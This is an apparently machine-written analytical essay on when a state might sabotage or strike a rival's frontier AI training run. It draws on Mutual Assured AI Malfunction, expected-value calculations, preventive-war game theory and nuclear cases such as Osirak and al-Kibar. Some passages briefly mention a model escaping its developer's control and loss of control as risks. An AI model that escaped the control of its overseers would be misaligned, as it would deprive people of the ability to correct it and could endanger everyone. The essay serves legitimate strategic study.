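# When to intervene against a suspected frontier AI training run: timing and observable signals

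## The decision and the terms it uses

A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Since 2025, some strategists, most of them American, have debated whether a government should ever use sabotage or open force to stop a rival state from finishing such a run, and when it would have to act. The debate stems from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, and of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr points out that if the United States or China thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence, it might fear economic, technological and military subjugation, a position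 in which great powers have sometimes started wars.

A government would probably have to decide on ambiguous evidence. Its intelligence agencies might find signs of a very large computing project that a rival has not declared. The signs could fit either a secret attempt to build a dangerously capable model or a commercial data centre whose owner avoids publicity. The government can act at once and risk attacking something harmless, or wait for better evidence and risk learning the truth too late. It can also ask to inspect the site, but that takes time and reveals to the rival that the project has been detected.

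In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which most of the later literature responds to, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable AI projects that threaten them, and think the threat of doing so gives a state leverage to demand inspections. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to live through a rival's advance by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons, without trying to change the pace of AI progress. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.

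### What a training run is

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, each time to slightly improve the model's output on some piece of data. Pretraining is the first and longest part, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data and acquires general abilities in the process. Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. This makes a general predictor good at particular work, such as writing software.

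During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault without starting again. An attack that destroys the chips therefore leaves the run's progress intact if a checkpoint survives. When training ends, the finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy of it and enough chips can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference.

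Two units recur in any discussion of scale, and it is easy to confuse them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts state the size of a training run as the total number of FLOP it consumed. An H100-equivalent is a measure of capacity: it expresses a stock of computing hardware as a number of H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. In practice a large run might get 40% of that, so 100,000 of them working for 100 days would deliver

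100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Half as many chips would take twice as long to reach the same total computation. An outsider who has counted the chips therefore knows how fast a project could go, but not how far it has gone or whether it is training anything.

Outsiders care about these totals because computing power tracks capability fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation above 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. But that correlation was calculated across past models, and a government has to assess a single model that it cannot test.

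Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human labour, might also alarm a rival, and it could matter more than a big pretraining run. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and an owner who then makes 10,000 copies of it. They calculate that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Much of that activity would be inference, so a government that watched only for the start of an enormous pretraining run could miss it.

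### Kinds of attack and kinds of error

A preemptive attack is meant to stop an assault that the attacker believes is about to happen. Destroying bombers that are fuelled and armed for a raid that night would be preemptive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, which would have been preventive because China did not yet have a bomb.

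By this standard, an attack on an unfinished model is almost always preventive. The harm follows only if the rival completes the run, the model turns out as capable as feared, and either the rival uses it aggressively or the model escapes the rival's control. The terms are used inconsistently in the AI literature. Hendrycks and colleagues write of both "preventive sabotage" and preemptive attacks, and Mazarr uses both words for much the same thing. The distinction matters because it is far easier to claim self-defence against an assault that is hours away.

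A state considering a preventive attack may be ahead or behind in AI development. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt a state into war to secure the technology's advantages for itself as well as to deny them to a rival. A leading state might attack to stay the only one with the technology, and a lagging state because it expects never to catch up.

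Whatever its motive, the government can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is judging a harmless project dangerous, as when missiles destroy a data centre that was running a consumer chatbot. A miss is failing to recognise a dangerous project in time, as when analysts classify an undeclared site as commercial cloud computing and learn its purpose only when the rival uses the model. A correct identification may be worth very little if it comes even a day after the rival has copied the finished weights to another site.

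A government that demands more proof before acting will have fewer false alarms but more misses. To reduce both, it needs better indicators. An indicator is something an outsider can observe that changes the probability that a suspected project is real or near completion. A sign that would look the same if the project were harmless is not an indicator, even if it stands out in satellite images.

An alarm can also be false because it is wrong about what the model would do, even if the training run is real. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how much power AGI would confer. James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state reliable, because nobody could test such a strike realistically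 and the defender could respond with decoys, randomisation and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a leader who thinks a rival is about to neutralise his deterrent may attack even if Fearon is right. Sarah Kreps accordingly sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when each side knows least about the other.

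### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

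The argument starts from what they call a strategic monopoly, an advantage that would upset the nuclear balance itself, for instance by exposing hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence work. Other AI-enabled weapons might let a state overpower its rivals in most respects but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Under a strategic monopoly, the rest of the world's survival would depend on the choices of one state. The argument is that a state racing to superintelligence endangers everyone's survival if it loses control of the system, and its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Either way, the other powers have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that understands this has reason not to begin.

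Hendrycks and colleagues describe the available responses as a ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want each power to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

All of this depends on states watching one another. In their account, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* the project poses an unacceptable risk, so the accuracy of that belief determines whether the system restrains a state seeking a monopoly or destroys an ordinary chatbot business. They rely first on espionage. They also propose inspections and mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accepted unarmed overflights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.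 More speculatively, they suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building a destabilising model.

Barnett and Scher (2025) examine this dependence in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI, and they think a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects carries a high risk of war. They argue that such a world stays stable only while states can see well into each other's projects and readily interfere with them. Security at the leading laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to follow progress and disrupt it. Nobody is in a position to set security at that level. They think conditions are probably favourable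 now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical case for deterrence and cooperation over racing, considers where one such change could lead. If frontier projects became very resistant to milder options such as cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be open force, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

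Mazarr's more basic complaint is that MAIM inverts the logic of its Cold War model. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, since the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate. MAIM instead relies on striking first. This contrast seems to hold for timing, because a government with ambiguous evidence could wait under MAD and still be able to respond later, while under MAIM waiting may forfeit the chance to respond at all. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection applies to a campaign to destroy a whole industry, but has less force against the sabotage of a single project, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind.

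### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The comparison is reasonable for controlling supply, because chips are physical objects that are hard to make and that few companies can produce, so a state can hope to know where they are. It is much less useful for judging when a rival's project has become dangerous.

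AI hardware has many ordinary civilian uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, with AI, whose civilian and military applications are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. A large building full of AI chips is not suspicious in itself, as an undeclared enrichment plant is, because a bank, a search company or a hospital network might be renting it.

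Software is also easy to copy. An attack on an enrichment plant destroys machines and material that the owner must replace, but a model can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained if its weights have been copied to another city. The owner still needs chips to run the model, so destroying hardware can slow a rival down even at a late stage.

A bomb programme needs a certain quantity of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and outsiders can treat its approach to that quantity as a warning that a bomb is near. AI has no equivalent material. More compute tends to give a more capable model, but no known number of FLOP corresponds to superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across different fields, and sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for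 a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise allows that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a much faster transition through automated research, but a fast transition would hardly be easier to date if the facility looked the same from outside. The most disputed part of MAIM is therefore where to set a red line, meaning a stated limit whose crossing should trigger a response.

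### Whether any government has adopted the idea

No government appears to have publicly adopted a policy of attacking or sabotaging a rival's training runs, though this rests on a limited search of the web and the news, which would not reveal a classified plan. The lack of a declared policy does not contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in, whether or not anyone has announced it. Mazarr's account of American and Chinese thinking does count against their description. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI wins", quoted by Kluth in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, also reflects the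 outlook of a government that intends to race.

Proposals have still moved closer to planning. In August 2026 the think tank CNAS urged the United States to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former official who wrote the report, includes missiles and bombs among the options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling these the most dangerous options, with the greatest risk of escalation. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing that May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

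## Weighing an attack now against an attack later

A government choosing between an attack now and an attack later can start with a calculation that ignores how the rival might react. Relative to never attacking, an attack now is then worth

p·s·L − C − (1 − p)·F.

The probability that the project is real is p, and s is the chance that an attack would stop a real project. L is the loss the government would suffer if a real project succeeded. C is the harm the government expects from attacking, whatever it hits, including the risk of retaliation and of a wider war. F is the added harm of hitting a harmless project, such as needless deaths and damage to the government's credibility the next time it raises an alarm.

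An invented example shows how the terms combine. Let p = 0.4, s = 0.8, L = 100, C = 10 and F = 20, in arbitrary units. The attack is worth

0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 − 0.6 × 20 = 32 − 10 − 12 = 10.

The result is positive even though the project is probably harmless. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which an attack now breaks even, (C + F) / (s·L + F), which is 0.3 here. Demanding near-certainty would make sense only if attacks did great harm compared with the danger, which they may well do. Setting C at 10 could represent a one-in-ten chance of starting a war as bad as the rival's success. If that chance were one in five, C would be 20 and the result would be zero.

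### What waiting buys and what it costs

Now suppose the government can wait for a better indicator, a test that picks out 80% of real projects but also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. It will attack only if the test comes back positive. Waiting has two costs. The attack becomes less likely to work, say because the owner has copied its checkpoints elsewhere, so s falls from 0.8 to 0.6. And with probability h a real project finishes before the government acts. Waiting is worth

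0.4 × 0.8 × (1 − h) × (0.6 × 100 − 10) − 0.6 × 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 16(1 − h) − 1.8.

This exceeds 10, the value of attacking now, only if h is below about 0.26. If a real project has more than roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the government does better to attack on the evidence it has.

The limit comes from a tradeoff between hitting harmless projects and missing real ones. If the government attacks now, it loses 18 on average by hitting harmless projects. Waiting for the test cuts that loss to 1.8, a reduction of 16.2. Attacking now also gains 28 on average from hitting real projects. The test misses a fifth of real projects, which lowers that gain to 22.4, and the fall in s lowers it further to 16. Waiting therefore gives up 12 to avoid a loss of 16.2, a net gain of 4.2 before counting the risk of being late. That gain justifies waiting only if the risk is small.

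If s stays at 0.8 during the wait, the limit on h rises to about 0.47. A government that was sure of keeping its ability to attack could therefore be much more patient. The table shows the effect of changing other numbers one at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of attacking now | Waiting is best if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.26 |
| s stays at 0.8 | 10 | 0.47 |
| The test makes no errors | 10 | 0.50 |
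| The test catches only half of real projects | 10 | never best |
| p is 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| p is 0.5 | 20 | never best |
| L is 50 | −6 | 0.72 |
| L is 200 | 42 | never best |

Even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for if a real project has a 50% chance of finishing first. A test that catches only half of real projects is never worth waiting for in this example, however few false alarms it gives, because the government would let too many real projects through. Better evidence is worth most to a government that is nearly indifferent between attacking now and not attacking. At p = 0.3, an attack now is worth zero, so the government loses nothing by holding off, and waiting is best unless a real project is very likely to finish first.

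The formula for waiting also assumes that the government would know if the project had finished and would then call off the attack. If it didn't know, it might attack anyway and suffer the consequences for no benefit. Accounting for that possible mistake lowers the limit on h from 0.26 to about 0.22.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The most serious weakness is that nobody knows how large L is. It is an average over everything that might follow if the rival succeeded, from a modest commercial lead to the loss of a nuclear deterrent. Two governments with the same satellite images could reach opposite decisions if one expected a strategic monopoly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and the other shared Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike. Attacking now is a mistake if L is 50 but better than waiting for the test if L is 200. At L = 1,000, the government would break even on an attack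 if it put the chance that the project was real at 4%.

That last figure is a reason to be suspicious of the method, because a government that can put in any number it likes for the danger can justify attacking on almost no evidence. A partial remedy is to include worst cases in the other terms too. Only the ratios between L, C and F matter, so if a war between nuclear powers would be as bad as the worst thing an AI project could do, even a modest chance of such a war raises C enough to offset a very large L.

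An attack may also delay a project instead of ending it, in which case the value of the delay should replace L. In the original example, an attack now would break even only if the delay were worth about 69, more than two-thirds of the value of permanent prevention. A year's delay could be worth that much if the government used it to reach an agreement or build defences, but very little if the rival rebuilt and finished. If an attack would set the rival back by six months whenever it came, the only drawback of waiting would be the risk of attacking after the project was complete.

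The calculation assumes a single attack, but a government whose attack fails might try again. If the second attempt had the same chance of success and the same cost, the option to make it would add 5.6 to the value of attacking now. It is more likely that the rival would move the work and hide it better after a failed attack, which would lower both s and the government's chance of finding the new site.

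All of these numbers depend on what the rival does, and the rival can guess how the government is reasoning. The rival may speed up if it expects an attack later, or abandon the project if it expects to get caught. It could also let a harmless project look suspicious rather than admit inspectors. Formal theories of preventive war, most of them written about nuclear weapons, try to account for these responses.

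### A programme that advances by chance

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe analyse a game between two states, here called the developer and the watcher. The developer can work on a nuclear weapon, and the watcher tries to follow its progress and can attack. In each of the game's many periods, the watcher either attacks or proposes how to divide whatever the two states are disputing. If the developer accepts the proposal, it then decides whether to work on the bomb.

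The programme has an early stage and a late stage. In each period of work, an early-stage programme has chance a of mastering the early stage, and a late-stage programme has chance b of producing a weapon. An early-stage programme can also pass through both stages in a single period, with chance a × b. In any period, the watcher may learn which stage the programme has reached, or may learn nothing. Everyone finds out immediately when the developer succeeds.

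The developer wants the bomb because, once it has one, the watcher would have to offer it better terms. Bas and Coe first consider the case without a deal, in which the watcher neither rewards the developer for holding back nor punishes it for working on the bomb. The developer then always works on it, because it loses nothing if it fails and permanently improves its position if it succeeds.

Whether the watcher would attack a programme that it knows to be in the late stage depends on how much power is about to shift. Let D be the fall in the watcher's chance of winning a war once the developer has the weapon, and K the combined cost of war to both states. Let w be the watcher's present chance of winning, c its own share of the cost, and d the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. The watcher attacks if

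b × d/(1 − d) × (D − K) > 1 − w + c.

The left side is the lasting loss the watcher expects if the programme succeeds in this period, minus the costs of war that peace avoids. The right side is the most it could gain in this period by staying at peace. With w = 0.9, c = 0.03, K = 0.06, b = 0.3 and d = 0.97, the watcher attacks if D is above about 0.07. So a watcher that cares about the future attacks, roughly, if the shift in power outweighs the cost of war. If it does not, the watcher never attacks and the developer eventually gets the bomb.

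If it does, the watcher tolerates the early stage and attacks once it learns that the programme has reached the late stage. It also attacks after a certain number of periods without news, because its suspicion grows. How fast it grows depends on which stage is harder. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the late stage is harder. By Bas and Coe's formula, the watcher's estimate that such a programme has reached the late stage is then 28% after one period without news, 47% after two, 60% after three and 70% after four. The estimate keeps rising towards certainty, because a programme that has run for a long time without producing a weapon is most likely stuck at the late stage.

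If the two numbers are swapped, so that the late stage is the easier one, the estimate never rises above 26%, because the watcher can reason that a programme that had reached an easy late stage would probably have succeeded by now. The low estimate is less reassuring than it seems, because such a programme can pass through the late stage too fast for the watcher to catch it there.

Surprise proliferation is therefore possible, because the developer may get through both stages before any news arrives and before the watcher's patience runs out. Against a watcher that attacks only on proof, the developer gets the bomb 59% of the time if b is 0.3 and the watcher has a 30% chance per period of learning the true stage. Raising the watcher's chance to 50% lowers the developer's success rate to 46%.

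A watcher that won't wait for proof runs the opposite risk of attacking too early. In the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, if it attacks after four periods without news, there is a 30% chance that the programme is still in the early stage. Bas and Coe call an attack at that stage a mistaken war, because the watcher could have waited longer. False alarms cannot happen in this version of the game, since the developer is always working on the bomb.

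Counterintuitively, a large increase in the speed of the programme usually makes the bomb less likely, because the watcher attacks sooner and this more than offsets the higher speed. Small increases make the bomb more likely, since they don't change when the watcher attacks.

Better monitoring generally makes the watcher more patient and mistaken wars rarer, but it can also help the developer. Suppose the watcher attacks after a single period without news, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If its chance of learning the stage rises from 10% to 50%, the probability that the developer gets the bomb rises from 3.2% to 4.6%. When the watcher learns that the programme is still in the early stage, it holds off, and each delay gives the developer another chance to succeed by luck. The developer benefits only when monitoring is poor and the watcher is impatient. If the watcher is more patient, better monitoring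 mostly helps it catch programmes in the late stage.

### How the theory fares against the nuclear record

Bas and Coe tested the theory on past nuclear programmes and concluded that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain the course of most of these confrontations. They counted a programme as nearing success when the low end of the estimated time to a bomb was four years or less. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary in the Chicago Policy Review, reports that peacetime preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of cases in which a programme appeared to be nearing success and 1.9% of cases in which it appeared further away. States seriously considered an attack more than 14 times as often in the first group.

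The direction fits the theory, but there is little evidence on actual attacks. The summary reports 219 cases, so 6% could be at most about 13 attacks, even if every case had been near success. The gap is much larger for serious consideration, which suggests that estimates of progress affect whether states consider an attack more than whether they carry one out. Nobody attacked in about 94% of the cases in which a bomb seemed close. This is consistent with the theory, because a watcher tolerates even a late-stage programme if war would harm it more than the shift in power would. But evidence of progress by itself is a poor predictor of an attack.

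Bas and Coe also had to make judgements about the data. They had mostly American intelligence estimates, which they used as a proxy for what other potential attackers believed. They excluded the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they judged that these were meant as punishment. They assumed that governments seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005, although few declassified records exist. They report that their results hold without these assumed cases.

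### When the rival might have no programme

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a state may start a preventive war without good evidence that its target is arming, because the target cannot credibly promise not to arm. A watcher that fears a false alarm needs a theory like this one, in which the suspect may be innocent.

War requires three conditions. The shift in power must be large enough, relative to the losses from war, that the watcher would rather fight than accept it. The developer must gain enough from the weapon to justify its cost. And detection must be poor enough that the developer can hope to finish in secret. When intelligence is very good, the threat of war keeps the developer from starting, and peace lasts. When it is worse, the watcher may attack a state that neither has the weapon nor is developing it, according to the summary of the argument in *Attacking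 the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017). Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the weapon is worth 10 to the developer and the programme costs 1. The watcher detects 80% of programmes and attacks every one it detects. If it always left a developer alone when it had no evidence, a secret programme would bring an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice its cost, so the developer would start one. To remove the temptation, the watcher would have to attack half the time even when it had seen nothing, which would cut the expected gain to 1. If it could detect 95% of programmes, a secret one would bring only 0.5 and the watcher could safely do nothing in the absence of evidence. (These figures leave out the damage done by the attack, which would strengthen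 the deterrent.)

A watcher is willing to attack only some of the time if attacking and holding off are worth the same to it. In this section's first example, they are worth the same when the probability that the project is real is 0.3, so seven in ten of the watcher's attacks without evidence would hit a developer with no programme. Making the attack more reliable would raise that share. If s rose from 0.8 to 1, the break-even probability would fall to 0.25, and three in four such attacks would be mistaken.

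In the longer version of Debs and Monteiro's game, a preventive war takes away the target's option to arm for only a limited number of periods. For an attack that only delays the target, this fits better than Bas and Coe's assumption that a war settles the dispute for good.

Jelnov and colleagues add the possibility of inspection. In their game, the developer can open its facilities to prove that it has no bomb, but some governments would rather be attacked, because opening up might make them look weak at home or expose them to other enemies. The watcher does not know which sort of government it faces. Its intelligence system gives the right answer with a known probability between 50% and 100%.

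Jelnov and colleagues find that more accurate intelligence makes the watcher more hesitant to attack, even after an alarm, because the developer also adjusts. A developer that expects to get caught rarely builds a bomb, and alarms about rare events are often wrong. If a detection system is right 90% of the time, an alarm is correct in 90% of cases when the developer builds a bomb half the time, but in only 32% of cases when the developer builds one 5% of the time.

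Poor intelligence can produce an even worse outcome. The developer builds nothing and the intelligence system correctly reports that there is no bomb, but the developer refuses inspection and the watcher attacks. This can happen because a report from an unreliable system does little to reduce the watcher's suspicion. If the watcher initially thought a bomb was as likely as not, and the system is right only 60% of the time, a report of no bomb still leaves a 40% chance of one, which is above the 30% at which the government in the first example would attack.

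These papers disagree with Bas and Coe about how better intelligence affects the developer because they make different assumptions. In Bas and Coe's game without a deal, the watcher does not respond to evidence that the developer is working, so better monitoring cannot deter work on the bomb and only changes when the watcher attacks. In the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Jelnov and colleagues, the prospect of detection can keep the developer from starting. An AI project resembles Bas and Coe's game if the state intends to race whatever its rival knows, and the other two models if the state would hold back when it expected to get caught.

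### Which assumptions hold for AI

The commitment problem carries over well to AI. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI could not credibly promise not to use it in later disputes, and a state that agreed to stop a project would still have the chips and researchers to restart it. Imperfect observation also carries over, as does the basic tradeoff between attacking sooner and waiting for better information.

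Chance also matters in AI. In the nuclear game, the watcher cannot predict when a stage will end. The length of a training run is easier to estimate, at least for a watcher that knows the number of chips and when the run started. Such a watcher could estimate h well for the end of the run but poorly for the moment the project becomes dangerous.

Bas and Coe also assume that a programme has a late stage which a watcher with good intelligence can recognise, so the watcher can wait for signs of it. If a dangerous AI project looks the same from outside in its last month as in its first, a government has less reason to wait, because waiting may reveal nothing useful. Ambiguous evidence justifies waiting only if the government expects it to become clearer in time to act.

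Their assumption that everyone learns of success at once is reasonable for a state that tests a bomb, but much less so for AI, because the owner of a finished model may use it quietly for months. A lack of news therefore doesn't show that the project is unfinished. In the earlier case, where a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the watcher in the nuclear game knows after five periods without news that the programme has not succeeded, so it puts an 80% chance on the early stage and 20% on the late stage. If success were invisible, the same numbers would give a 59% chance that the project was still in the early stage, 15% that it was in the late stage and 26% that it had already finished. The watcher would then be more likely to have missed the late stage than to catch it.

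Training runs are also faster than nuclear programmes. The Bas and Coe test treats a programme as close when it might succeed within four years, and their game moves in periods because a government that decides to tolerate a programme will turn to other business until some time has passed or new intelligence arrives. A training run may last only a few months. If a government reviewed its evidence as rarely as in the nuclear case, a project could pass through both stages between two reviews. When a and b are both 0.7, the chance of this in a single period is 49%. In the nuclear game, large increases in either number generally reduce the watcher's patience and make mistaken wars more common. To avoid both surprise and haste, a government would need to review its evidence much more often.

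In Bas and Coe's game, a war also ends the programme for good, and the developer cannot threaten the watcher with anything comparable. Neither assumption fits the United States and China. Copied weights could survive an attack, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Each also has its own AI industry, so each is both watcher and developer. If one attacked, the other could strike back at its data centres, which raises C. Each might also fear that the other was about to attack first, which reduces the value of waiting. This fear is absent from the nuclear game because only one side in it decides whether to attack.

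The loss, L, also differs. In Bas and Coe's game, war never occurs once the developer has the bomb; the watcher just accepts worse terms. This caps L, and people who fear a strategic monopoly or a loss of control would reject that cap. A government therefore can't use the nuclear theories to work out how confident it must be before attacking an AI project, because the answer depends on L, which those theories fix by assumption.

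Debs and Monteiro's game is closer to the AI case because it allows for an innocent target. But an innocent AI developer may look just like a guilty one and has commercial secrets to protect, so refusing an inspection is weak evidence of its intentions. A watcher that treated refusal as proof of guilt would repeat the error in Jelnov and colleagues' worst outcome.

The same features make it harder to replace an attack with an agreement. In a separate paper, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to strike a deal over a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or appears close to success, and least likely in between. Late deals are easier to enforce because the watcher would attack at once if the developer cheated, but they must be more generous, so a developer that expects a late offer may turn down an early one. A watcher that could not tell when an AI project was close to success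 might never know when to make the late offer. It would have to rely on an early deal, which the developer could break with less fear of attack.

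## What strikes on nuclear programmes show about timing

Governments have often had to choose between attacking a rival's nuclear programme and waiting for better evidence. They usually had a deadline in mind. It tended to be the day an attack would become too dangerous or stop working, which could come years before the rival would have a bomb.

### Reactors struck before they ran

Iraq bought a research reactor, which became known as Osirak, from France in 1976 and built it at Tuwaitha, on the edge of Baghdad. A reactor can help a state build a bomb because it turns some of the uranium inside it into plutonium, which the state can extract. Iraq said the reactor was for science. France had supplied it for peaceful use only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had the right to inspect it. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it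 to make bombs anyway.

Israel's stated deadline was when the reactor would go critical, meaning that its chain reaction would sustain itself. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but after a reactor has run for a while, the fuel also contains intensely radioactive waste, which bombs could scatter over the surroundings, in this case a capital city. Loading the fuel is a late warning, because start-up can follow soon afterwards. In the choice between attacking now and attacking later, the harm done by attacking (C) therefore jumps on a date that outsiders can roughly predict, even though the probability that the project is dangerous (p) may not have changed and the bomb may still be years off.

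The Israeli government expected Iraq's Osirak reactor to start in July or September 1981 and bombed it on 7 June. Israel's election on 30 June was a second deadline, because Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that a successor would let the reactor start. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, records that Iranian jets had already attacked Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did only minor damage. The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

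In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that showed a reactor nearing completion. North Korea had helped build it. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and Bush refused. He later wrote that the raid would have been easy for the air force, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it began operating.

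Olmert and Bush had much the same evidence and reached opposite decisions. A Syrian bomb would have threatened neighbouring Israel far more than the United States. Bush was already fighting a war in Iraq that had begun with a false alarm, so another attack carried more political risk for him.

Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to act as if it had lost nothing. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the attack. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor, but civil war broke out in 2011, so it is hard to say how long the raid alone would have delayed the programme.

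An attack on a running reactor can release radioactive material, whereas an attack on a data centre would release nothing more in the last week of a training run than in the first. The nearest equivalent to a reactor starting up is the owner copying a useful checkpoint to another site, but outsiders would see no warning of that comparable to a delivery of reactor fuel.

### The dispute over Osirak

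In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the raid on Osirak, long cited as proof that a well-timed attack works, had mixed effects. It set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq ran the programme very inefficiently, but a decade later it stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Patrick Sullivan, director of the Modern War Institute at West Point, writes in an essay for the institute that Saddam Hussein responded to the raid with a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and that work on the weapon itself was under way by 1987. Sullivan thinks Iraq might have succeeded if it had not given an American-led coalition cause to bomb it in 1991.

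Other critics doubt that the reactor was much of a threat. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and if Iraq had tried, France would probably have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it fought the American-led coalition over Kuwait. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked David Ivry, who had commanded the Israeli air force during the raid, for making the war easier. Braut-Hegghammer's own account partly supports the defenders, since she finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Defenders also doubt that Saddam's ambitions began in 1981. If he had wanted the option of a bomb all along, the raid changed the form of the programme more than its aim.

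Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq work much harder on another. Nobody can know whether this brought a bomb closer, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. It is clearer that the raid made Iraq's programme harder to monitor. French engineers worked at Osirak and inspectors visited it, whereas Iraq hid the later programme from both. Fuhrmann explains that the American bombing in 1991 missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

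The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on the wider record, similarly concludes that a limited attack may halt a programme for a time but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It argues that the risk is greatest in states that already have advanced nuclear skills, because they can resume the work on their own.

### Iraq in 2003: a war on a mistaken estimate

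After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than American analysts had believed. The memory of that underestimate contributed to a false alarm in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and, left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade. An important piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a bomb.

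By the agencies' estimate, the deadline was years away unless Iraq bought bomb material abroad. President Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be a nuclear explosion. The army had a much shorter deadline, since it could not easily keep an invasion force waiting in the Gulf through the summer.

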